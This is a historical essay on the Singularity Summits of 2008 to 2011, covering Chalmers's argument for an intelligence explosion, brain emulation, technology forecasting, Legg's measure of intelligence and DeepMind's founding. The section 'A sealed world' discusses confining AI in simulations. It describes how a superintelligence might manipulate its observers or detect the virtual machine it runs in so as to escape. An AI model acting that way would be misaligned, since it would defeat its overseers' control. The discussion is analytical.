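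AI has since advanced a long way without a theory of the brain or an understanding of the neural code. Engineers trained large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and these networks can write, program and do mathematics. Their units derive from a simplified model of neurons that dates from the 1940s.

Horgan was right about neuroscience but wrong that capable AI depended on it. Faster computers did bring capable AI nearer, because learning methods that had done little on small machines worked well on large ones. Horgan reported Minsky's admission that computers could not tell cats from dogs unless somebody painstakingly programmed them to. By early 2014, a network that learned from labelled examples had won a public contest by correctly classifying nearly 99 per cent of photographs of cats and dogs.

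Kurzweil was right to expect rapid progress but wrong about how it would happen. If the resolution of brain scans had doubled every year for twenty years, they would have become about a million times sharper. Scans of living people improved far less than that. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has more than half a million times as many. Kurzweil has since acknowledged how little today's AI resembles the brain. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* quotes him on the "arcane mathematical and statistical processes" that these systems use instead of anything people would recognise as their own thinking.

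He had also been right that hardware would not be enough. By the time Horgan revised his article, some supercomputers had passed 10 quadrillion operations a second without gaining minds. They needed suitable learning methods and data. Kurzweil's point about the genome does fit the new systems in one respect, since the program that trains a language model is very short compared with what the model learns.

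None of this has settled Horgan's doubts about uploading or consciousness. An upload has to preserve a particular person, while a language model can be useful without resembling anyone's brain. Koch later wrote in Scientific American that early game-playing and translation programs had been easy to belittle, but that computers "relentlessly improved" until nobody laughed at them. He treated whether they could be conscious as a separate question.

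Horgan's criticism also had little bearing on the views of the institute hosting him. He interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and the interview went badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil, as he later admitted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Yudkowsky's argument for an intelligence explosion does not require anyone to scan a brain, so ignorance of the neural code is a weak objection to it.

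### Robots and jobs

Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, gave a talk about unemployment that did not depend on consciousness. He said that 50 million people would lose their jobs when robots could replace them. His examples included McDonald's waitresses, Wal-Mart shop assistants, drivers, construction workers and teachers. If he meant the United States, that was about a third of the roughly 145 million Americans who had jobs in 2008.

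The usual reply is that people found new jobs when earlier machines destroyed old ones. The unemployment Brain described would last only if robots could also do the new jobs, or spread faster than people could retrain. He evidently thought they might, telling the audience, "We're in the process of creating the second intelligent species."

At the 2008 summit, Cynthia Breazeal of MIT showed a video of Leonardo, a robot that could recognize when a person believed something false and act accordingly. Wood reports that the audience applauded spontaneously, but a summary reprinted by the Daily Grail calls the day's demonstrations of machine emotion and social ability "downright pitiful".

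A year later the financial crisis, not robots, pushed American unemployment to 10 per cent, and it then fell for most of the next decade. AI later began to do a large share of some people's work, starting with writing and programming, which are not among the examples Wood recorded. Restaurants and building sites have been harder to automate.

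## 2009: philosophers and theorists in New York

In 2009 the Singularity Institute held the summit outside California for the first time, in New York. The institute's new president, Michael Vassar, told Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI, that the move would open the event to the East Coast and Europe. He also wanted to add consciousness, life extension, quantum computing and forecasting methods to the usual subjects. Company founders and corporate laboratories had dominated the programme in San Jose the year before. In New York eleven of the speakers worked at universities, and four came from the institute, up from one in San Jose.

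Bailey put the audience at about 900 in a report published by *Reason* and reposted in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009). Two London hedge fund managers told *Forbes* that they had flown in because the singularity was vital to their long-term investing. Ross says in *Singularity Summit 2009*, a digest of the press reports, that Peter Thiel asked everyone to vote on which of seven futures worried them most. The choices included killer robots, engineered plagues and a singularity that takes too long to happen.

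Anna Salamon, a recent addition to the institute's research staff, spoke first. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion might be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill everybody, and that a controlled one could save what people care about. An uncontrolled explosion would be deadly, she reasoned, because a powerful AI would rearrange matter to suit its goals, and most ways of rearranging a person are fatal. She doubted some people's expectation that AI would keep humans as trading partners, because it could probably design better ones. She hoped that designers would not need to predict every possible mind, as long as they could build one that they could predict.

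Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, imagined AI that searches through all possible programs for useful ones, and he saw no immediate threat of extinction in it. Salamon could have answered with Omohundro's 2007 argument that searching takes matter and energy too.

### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher then at the Australian National University, is best known for asking why brain processes come with conscious experience at all. He had been interested in the intelligence explosion since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory. The summit's invitation spurred him to think further about it, which led to his paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010). He wanted to set out the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong.

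He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

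If all three are true, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motives, as when people prevent the research because they decide a singularity would be bad. Chalmers did not define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

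Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

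The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but improving the process does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution are easier to improve in ways that increase intelligence.

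Wood (2009) reported in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* that Chalmers had compared these methods in his talk, calling direct programming "really hard", learning "still hard", and simulated evolution "where my money is". So far learning has been more successful, producing ChatGPT and its successors. One listener, in the blog post *David Chalmers* (2009), found the argument plausible, except for its assumption that intelligence above the human level is possible. Chalmers's answer in the paper is that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit the upper limit of intelligence.

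The third premise is Good's feedback loop. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains keep halving instead, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

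Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious objection of this kind. He replied that small differences in ability can make large differences in what people design, since Alan Turing helped to invent the computer while an average person invents nothing important. That is true, but it compares people at a single moment, so it doesn't show that the next improvement will be as easy to find as the last one. Chalmers also admitted that the argument depends on how you measure intelligence, as the evidence from chess ratings does.

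He therefore offered a version that does not rely on a single measure of intelligence. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write programs that program better still. Improving that ability must also improve others. Chalmers found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, though an excellent designer might create happy systems.

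His own forecast was cautious by the standards of the summits. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. He expected motives to be the most likely obstacle. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then develop human-level AI first.

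### A sealed world

Chalmers then asked how people could survive such an explosion. His preferred safeguard was to develop AI inside a simulated world, where it could not act on the real one. People could watch the simulation and decide whether its inhabitants were safe to let out. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity". Wood lists its rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (the way out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), provide no outside input, and go slowly.

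The rule about input matters because an AI that knows about people can manipulate them. It could promise to cure diseases in return for access to the internet. Even if nobody spoke to it, a superintelligence that had read human texts could work out how to behave so that its observers would release it.

By the time he wrote the paper, Chalmers had concluded that a perfectly sealed world was impossible, or at least pointless, because watching the AI lets some information out, and the AI is useless if nothing comes out. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed, but that the method might give people some time to study earlier, weaker systems and was safer than starting with robots.

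Readers of Wood's report had other objections. Martin Budden found the idea of caging an intelligence repugnant, and expected an AI that grew up in isolation to see people as jailers. Another commenter, gwern, pointed out that ordinary programs have often detected that they are running inside a virtual machine. Chalmers shared some of the moral worry. He thought switching off the simulated beings would be a form of genocide if they were conscious, and suggested slowing their clock instead.

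Developers of language models have since done nearly the opposite, training their systems on human writing and connecting many of them to the internet. Sealing these systems in a simulation would have deprived them of the data that made them capable, a practical objection Chalmers did not foresee. His worry about what an AI could learn from human texts applies directly to these systems.

Chalmers also considered giving AI good values from the start. On the view he associated with David Hume, a perfectly rational mind can want anything at all. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might also bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view, which makes choosing an AI's values much more urgent.

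### The replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses, and Chalmers (2012) answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He counted about fifteen as favourable or sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as thoroughly sceptical.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked the third premise, arguing that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every improvement to be at least a certain size. His logic was right, but McDermott can still deny that machines will keep making improvements that large. Chalmers's better reply was that even if algorithms hit a limit, a machine that did the work of the five-year Manhattan Project in one second would be far beyond any person. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the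 question.

Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom found a subtler problem with the argument from evolution. Intelligent life may be so improbable that it appears on very few planets. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on one of them, so its evolution here does not show that it was easy. Chalmers thought that octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately, were some evidence for his argument. But he accepted enough of the objection to give the argument a secondary role and rely mainly on brain emulation.

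Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, and culture develops too, so people might eventually reach superintelligence without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers calculated that 300 years of such gains would add 90 points, which is impressive but far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. He didn't think cultural growth could close that gap within centuries either.

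The philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that would not explode, according to the blog post *The Singularity, Again*. Chalmers's second version of the argument is a fair answer, because it needs only one trick that improves itself and helps with the others. People have to find out by experiment whether programming is such a trick.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley replied with a parody of the argument. If a superteacher is someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher, then a superteacher could train even better teachers, because training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers thought the parody probably fails because pupils' brains have limits, and because a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better. Machines may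 escape the limits of the brain, but the second difficulty also applies to the proportionality thesis.

Two contributors proposed safeguards. Ben Goertzel wanted an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would stop anyone from building a stronger one until the risks were clearer. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so a rival project would probably be ahead by the time the nanny was ready. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thought people should never release a confined AI, however benign it seemed. Chalmers expected somebody to build an unconfined AI eventually and wanted the first one to be benign.

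### Copying a brain

Chalmers described four possible outcomes for people in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He preferred integration, which would probably mean leaving the biological brain behind. In the talk he favoured replacing neurons one at a time with digital equivalents while the person stayed awake, so that there was no obvious point at which one person ended and another began. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) asked why a superior intelligence would want to merge with people at all.

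Whole brain emulation, a detailed working copy of a particular brain in a computer, was a recurring subject at the summits. MIRI lists Modha's 2008 talk under that name and a 2012 talk by Hanson on a society of emulated minds. At the 2009 summit in New York, Anders Sandberg presented a technical roadmap and estimated that a human emulation was 20 years away. He thought engineers would have to base the first AI on a human brain. If so, the quirks of one volunteer might end up in every later copy of the software.

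Chalmers was much less hopeful about the date. In his 2012 reply, he allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for anything important still missing, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Researchers finished the fruit fly's wiring diagram only in 2024, which makes his caution look sensible.

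Randal Koene, a neuroengineer, wanted people to start working on brain emulation immediately. He argued that people who lived longer would still be vulnerable to accidents and scarce resources, and would be no smarter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, called the mind a "kluge", an engineer's word for a clumsy solution that works well enough. He said evolution had given people superb vision but a terrible memory, which needs the right cue to retrieve anything. Marcus thought a more logical computer system could reduce such errors. A faithful emulation would preserve them, and removing them would first require understanding how the brain works.

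Kurzweil, closing the first day, told Chalmers that nobody planned to emulate a brain and stop there. According to The New Atlantis, he said the engineering itself would teach people how intelligence works. That is possible, since researchers can pause a simulation and change one part at a time, which they cannot do to a living brain. But as Horgan had objected the year before, a complete copy of a brain would not in itself explain how the brain works.

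### Testing the curves

The next day Kurzweil spoke on the "ubiquity and predictability" of exponential growth in information technology, and Béla Nagy of the Santa Fe Institute then compared ways of forecasting that growth. Kurzweil had long illustrated his case with curves fitted to past data, while Nagy's group asked which formulas would have predicted later data.

Their published study, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used the costs and output of 62 technologies. For each one, they pretended to be standing at some date in the past, fitted a formula to the data up to then, and checked its forecast against what happened. They tested five main formulas and a variant of Wright's with a time lag:

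| Formula | What determines the cost of one unit |
|---|---|
| Moore | The passage of time |
| Wright | The total number ever made |
| Goddard | The number made each year |
| Sinclair and colleagues | The number made each year and the total ever made |
| Nordhaus | The passage of time and the total ever made |

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Theodore Wright had proposed his in 1936, and it amounts to learning by doing. If *x* is the total number made so far, then

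cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

where *B* and *w* are constants for each technology. The two laws do equally well for a simple reason, which Devendra Sahal had pointed out in 1979. If the total produced grows exponentially, so that *x* = *A*e^(*gt*), then Wright's formula becomes

cost = *B* *A*^(−*w*) × e^(−*wgt*)

and this is Moore's law, with cost falling exponentially over time. Nagy and colleagues found that production really had grown roughly exponentially for most of the technologies.

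Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions once production stops growing. Suppose a product gets 20 per cent cheaper whenever the total made doubles, and each doubling takes three years. If yearly output then stays flat, the next doubling takes nearly five years and the one after that nearly ten. Wright's law therefore predicts that progress will slow down, while Moore's law predicts another 20 per cent drop every three years. Moore's law may have held only because people kept building more factories, so its success doesn't show that progress depends on time alone.

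The study supports Kurzweil's general claim that technology improves regularly enough to forecast. The pattern also held in many industries outside information technology, the only field Kurzweil usually said he was talking about when he defended the claim. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had also argued in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) that computing's long-term growth was faster than exponential, as Kurzweil believed.

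It gives much less support to his dates for AI. The 62 curves track the cost of things people already knew how to make, and nobody in 2009 knew how to make a mind. The forecasts were also less accurate further into the future. The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly, typically by 2.5 per cent a year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. The economist William Nordhaus, who devised one of the losing formulas, added in *Moore's law found to apply to evolution of technologies beyond transistors* that such laws work only for technologies that survive. An investor can't use a sample of successful technologies to predict which young ones will succeed.

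### Kurzweil's critics and Salamon's sum

Kurzweil gave a second talk that day, on his critics. He listed tasks that computers now did but that people had once said they never would, and observed that people stop being impressed by an achievement once they know how it works. This is a good answer to people who simply find AI hard to believe, but not to Horgan or Hofstadter, who had asked for reasons to believe the dates. The New Atlantis complained that he was replying to common misconceptions instead of his best critics.

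Kurzweil also argued against giving up dangerous technologies altogether, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000. He said that a ban would sacrifice great benefits, require a totalitarian government to enforce it, and drive the work underground. These objections apply more to a complete ban than to the treaties and rules that Hibbard had asked for in 2006. Kurzweil advised people to practise the values they want future AI to have, which leaves open how the AI would acquire them.

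Salamon, who had opened the summit, also closed it, with a talk called "How much it matters to know what matters". She complained that people make huge decisions without doing simple sums. Some spend four years at medical school, for instance, without first comparing salaries. To use invented numbers, if an evening's research has a 1 per cent chance of leading a student to a career worth $300,000 more, the evening is worth $3,000 on average. In general, the value of research is the chance that it changes a decision multiplied by the gain from that change.

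She then applied the method to AI. According to The New Atlantis, she put the risk at 7 per cent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion:

0.07 × 7,000,000,000 = 490,000,000

That is an expected loss of 490 million lives, which she then valued in dollars. She concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the singularity and give money to AI research and to the Singularity Institute, her employer.

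The value of a donation also depends on the share of the risk that research would remove. If a $100 million programme removed a thousandth of it, the programme would save 490,000 lives on average, at about $200 each, making it one of the best charities in the world. If it removed only a millionth, it would save 490 lives at about $200,000 each, and many other charities do better. If it mainly helped somebody build dangerous AI sooner, it would lead to more deaths.

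Uncertainty about the size of the population hardly affects the result, since everyone knows it to within a few per cent. The 7 per cent figure matters more, but even cutting it to 0.7 per cent would change the answer only tenfold. The estimate of the research's effect could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and nobody had a track record on which to base it. Counting future generations, as Salamon had suggested in her opening talk, would raise the stakes enormously but would not make that effect any easier to estimate.

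## 2010: brain science, biology and the founders of DeepMind

Salamon had closed the 2009 summit by asking people to pay for research on AI risk, but the next summit mostly covered other subjects. It took place in August 2010 in a San Francisco hotel ballroom that had 1,100 seats, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2010). TIME magazine later drew on it for a cover story. Michael Vassar announced a shift towards neuroscience, biology and what Vinge had called "intelligence amplification", making people smarter instead of building smarter machines. In the press release, posted as *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco*, he called amplification "the other route to the Singularity".

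Ellen Heber-Katz spoke about mice that regrow damaged tissue, Brian Litt about connecting brains to machines, and Irene Pepperberg, who studied African grey parrots, about non-human intelligence. Ben Goertzel spoke about using AI against ageing. The magician James Randi asked whether scientific consensus exists. The press release also announced a talk by Joe Tsien, who had made smarter rats and mice by altering the molecules involved in learning, but MIRI doesn't list one.

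Amplification could in principle produce a feedback loop like Good's, since smarter people might find better ways to make people smarter. But if the method is genetic, each round takes about 20 years, because the children have to grow up first. Even if each round produced 1.1 times as much improvement as the last, the total after a century would be less than eight times the first improvement. Implants or drugs might work faster.

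### Hassabis and the brain's algorithms

Demis Hassabis was 34 and a research fellow in neuroscience at University College London. At 13 he had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and he had designed video games before taking a PhD on memory and imagination. He wanted to build AGI. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis told the summit that researchers had tried two approaches and that both were wrong.

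Researchers in symbolic AI, which was popular in the 1980s and 1990s, try to write down all the rules that a thinking system needs. Hassabis thought the brain's way of organising thought was too subtle for that. Other researchers were trying to copy the brain's physical networks into a computer, which he compared to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought they were looking at the wrong level, like someone trying to learn how Microsoft Excel works by watching a computer's transistors.

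He proposed to study how the brain processes information and to write programs that use the same methods. Two days before the talk, he said in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". But he added that the brain works under constraints that silicon does not share, so a program might carry out the same method quite differently. He thought AGI through brain emulation was at least 50 years away.

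Aviation is a fair comparison, since engineers took the principle of lift from birds and left out the feathers and the flapping. But it is hard to know beforehand which parts of the brain AI researchers need to copy and which they can leave out, and Hassabis had no general rule for this.

He most wanted to find out how a brain gets from perceptions to concepts. He said no existing learning algorithm was good at getting from images to abstract knowledge, such as the concept of a city or an object's height and weight. He hoped brain scans and recordings from single cells would show how people do it. One of his examples at the summit was sleep, during which the brain seems to replay the day's experiences and draw general principles from them. He said AI researchers should build systems that do the same.

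Hassabis's company, DeepMind, later used replay in its program for learning Atari games, published in 2015. The program stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, so it could learn from one event many times. In a short piece for *Nature* in 2012, printed alongside Brooks's *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, Hassabis wrote that neuroscience can be a source of new algorithms, or of evidence that an existing algorithm is plausibly part of a general intelligence. Replay is a better example of the second use, because the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique in 1992 for engineering reasons.

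Neuroscience had less to do with how AI came to handle concepts. Hassabis expected a machine's words to get their meaning from the senses. But language models learned from text first, and could discuss cities, heights and weights before most of them could process an image. The brain science was not always solid either. Hodson notes that in 2018 a team of Australian researchers questioned the findings of Hassabis's PhD.

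### Legg's formula for intelligence

Anyone trying to build AGI needs a way to tell whether one system is more intelligent than another. Shane Legg, a New Zealander whom Hassabis had met at University College London, gave a talk called "Universal measures of intelligence". He had worked out such a measure with Marcus Hutter, who had spoken at the 2009 summit.

They began with words. After collecting some 70 definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formula makes each part of that sentence exact. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, state it in this form:

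Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. An agent is anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
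- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.

The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test.

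An example adapted from a game in their paper shows how the sum works. In each of 100 rounds, an agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and it earns 0.01 for each correct guess. In the trick game, both coins always land heads. In the fair game, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. Suppose these are the only two environments, and that on reference machine A the trick game takes 3 bits and the fair game takes 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. On machine B, the lengths are swapped.

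| Agent | Reward in trick game | Reward in fair game | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses two heads | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.063 |
| Always guesses one head | 0 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| Guesses one head, but switches to two after ten double heads in a row | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.128 | 0.091 |

For the third agent on machine A, the sum is 0.90 × 1/8 + 0.50 × 1/32 = 0.128. This agent is the only one that learns, but on machine A it scores slightly lower than one that always makes the same guess. With more environments, such as a game in which both coins always land tails, fixed guesses would do worse and learning would help. But the example also shows that the ranking can depend on the reference machine, and no machine is the natural choice. Bill Hibbard, who had protested about the speakers at the first summit, pressed this objection in 2009.

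Nobody can calculate the real score, because finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A computer can approach the right answer from one side, but nobody can tell how close it has come. Hutter's AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score, is impossible to build for similar reasons.

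Legg and Veness got round this by sampling. They generated programs at random, bit by bit, and let each one act as an environment. A particular 10-bit program turns up once in 1,024 tries and a particular 11-bit program half as often, so simple environments get their extra weight without anyone having to work out *K*. The estimate is then just the average reward over *N* programs:

estimated Υ(π) = (1/*N*) × Σ (reward in program *i*)

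They wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the other agents ranked as expected: an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action did worst, standard learning algorithms did better, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, did best. MC-AIXI learns slowly and did not rank first in shorter trials.

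Legg and Veness took the expected order as showing that the test is not absurd, and concluded little else from it. They had tried only one reference machine and some small variations on it. Another group had used a related test in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspected that that test's patterns were random in a way that suits algorithms. If they were right, a test of "universal" intelligence can still favour one kind of mind through its choice of environments.

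The weighting is also open to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A practical objection is that skill at the jobs people most want AI to do would hardly affect the score, except where it carries over to simple puzzles. Running a hospital, for example, is a far more complicated environment than a coin game, and if it takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it counts 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less. Legg and Veness saw that a reference machine resembling the real world would help, but such a machine is much harder to design.

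### Sejnowski and Bray on copying biology

Hassabis had dismissed brain emulation as a route to AGI. At the end of the first day, Terry Sejnowski and Dennis Bray debated emulation under the title "Will we soon realistically emulate biological systems?" (*Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*). Sejnowski ran the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, and Bray studied cells at Cambridge.

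Bray spent half an hour on how a single cell works and what biologists still did not know about it. Baker, who was in the audience, writes in *Singularity* that Bray then pointed out that a brain has 100 billion neurons with poorly understood connections, and asked how anyone could model a machine on something they don't understand. Sejnowski showed a simulation of a neuron releasing a chemical signal, set to the music from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He agreed that the complexity was daunting but expected growing computer power to overcome it. He said incomplete models would show researchers what was missing, so they could look for it.

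The press release had said Sejnowski believed people were ten years from being able to upload themselves, but his own article that April, *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (Sejnowski, 2010), was far more careful. He wrote that the largest simulations looked more like sleep or epilepsy than a cat's behaviour, and that a human-scale one would at best resemble "a baby brain, or perhaps a psychotic one". He thought there might be no need to build a cat, "since we already have fully functional cats and humans", and was more interested in using the brain's principles in cars and power grids.

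In *Brain vs. Machine*, Bray (2011) found "every reason to be optimistic" about machines doing what people's minds do. In a 2012 contribution to *Nature*, he recommended silicon to anyone who only wanted intelligent machines. But he objected to the idea that a line of code could stand in for a synapse, which contains hundreds of kinds of protein. He argued that nobody knew how to reproduce emotion or consciousness in a machine, so microchips probably lacked something important.

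That last step is weak, because not knowing how to do something with a chip is no evidence that a chip can't do it. The proteins are a better argument. If a model needed 300 numbers for each synapse instead of one, it would require about eight more doublings of computing power, which Moore's law would supply in roughly 16 years. But even with faster computers, researchers would have to find out what the 300 numbers are and how they affect one another. By relying on exponential growth, Sejnowski answered the part of Bray's objection that was about size, but only partly answered the rest.

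Kurzweil's talk, "The mind and how to build one", started a similar quarrel online. The biologist PZ Myers attacked it, relying on press reports. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, Kurzweil said that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and that he had listed many kinds of study, from studies of single neurons to scans of whole networks. This fits his earlier argument, which used the genome to set a limit on how complicated the brain's design could be. He still expected the brain to be worked out by about 2030, according to *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010).

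In 2026 there is still no working emulation of a human brain, or even of a mouse's. The best results are for flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from the fruit fly's wiring diagram. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted neurons that make a real fly extend its proboscis to feed. The model treated neurons as simple points and included none of Bray's proteins, so Sejnowski was right that a crude model can teach people something. But this model could not learn, and it left out the hormones and other chemicals that change how a hungry fly behaves.

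In 2025 another group published a wiring diagram of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about half a billion synapses. A whole mouse brain is around 500 times larger than that sample, and a human brain is more than a million times larger. Bray was right about the timing, but how much of the chemistry an emulation needs is still unknown.

### The meeting with Thiel

Hassabis also came to San Francisco to get one minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. He had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and Hodson calls the lecture "an alibi". Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since his schooldays, were starting a company called DeepMind. Its logo appeared in public for the first time in the corner of the lecture's opening slide.

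Thiel was a sensible choice of investor, since few others in 2010 would have taken a plan to build AGI seriously. He had recommended AI to venture investors at the 2007 summit, and Hodson reports that in 2009 Thiel said his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive.

Hassabis later described his approach to the New York Times, and Business Insider repeated the story. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about that first. He said that the bishop and the knight have the same nominal value but very different strengths, and that the best players understand how to use the difference. Thiel was interested enough to meet all three founders the next day. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis said. In Hodson's version, the year was spent getting invited. Both may be true, since getting invited was part of the preparation.

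The accounts differ more over Yudkowsky's role. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, describes the summit as an annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted. He spoke at it, but the Singularity Institute ran it and other people there organised it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded. Hodson's account of the meeting does not mention Yudkowsky and attributes the initiative entirely to Hassabis.

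Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who spoke at the next two summits, also invested in DeepMind through his fund. He is often named with Thiel as an original backer, but he wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that the fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

Hodson reports that Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised, which at the exchange rates of the time is close to the $2.25 million reported by the New York Times. DeepMind, which meant to build AGI, therefore got most of its first money through a conference whose organisers feared that somebody would build AGI carelessly. The company's official founding date is 15 November 2010, three months after the summit.

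## 2011 and 2012: Watson, economic stagnation and forecasts of AI

In February 2011 Watson, an IBM computer system, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Jennings had won a record 74 games in a row in 2004. Watson finished with $77,147, and the two men had $45,600 between them. When the summit returned to New York that October, the speakers included Jennings and David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson team.

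### How Watson found its answers

*Jeopardy!* clues cover so many subjects that IBM could not build a database for each. Ferrucci's team found about 2,500 kinds of answer in a sample of 20,000 clues. The team explained its method in *AI Magazine* in 2010. Watson first worked out what kind of answer a clue required. It then searched a large store of documents, without using the internet, and collected hundreds of possible answers. More than 50 small programs scored each answer on different evidence, such as dates, places and wording. A final program, trained on old clues, turned the scores into a level of confidence, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough.

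One of the team's examples was the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." A simple search favours Bolivia, because newspapers have often reported its border dispute with Chile. Watson's geographical evidence for Argentina, the correct answer, outweighed the news stories. An ordinary processor needed about two hours for each clue. IBM divided the work among 2,880 processor cores, which works out to about 2.5 seconds per clue.

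Watson's worst mistake came in the category "U.S. Cities", where it answered "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Ferrucci explained that Watson had learned not to rely on category titles, since the answers often don't match them. Its confidence was low, so it had bet only $947.

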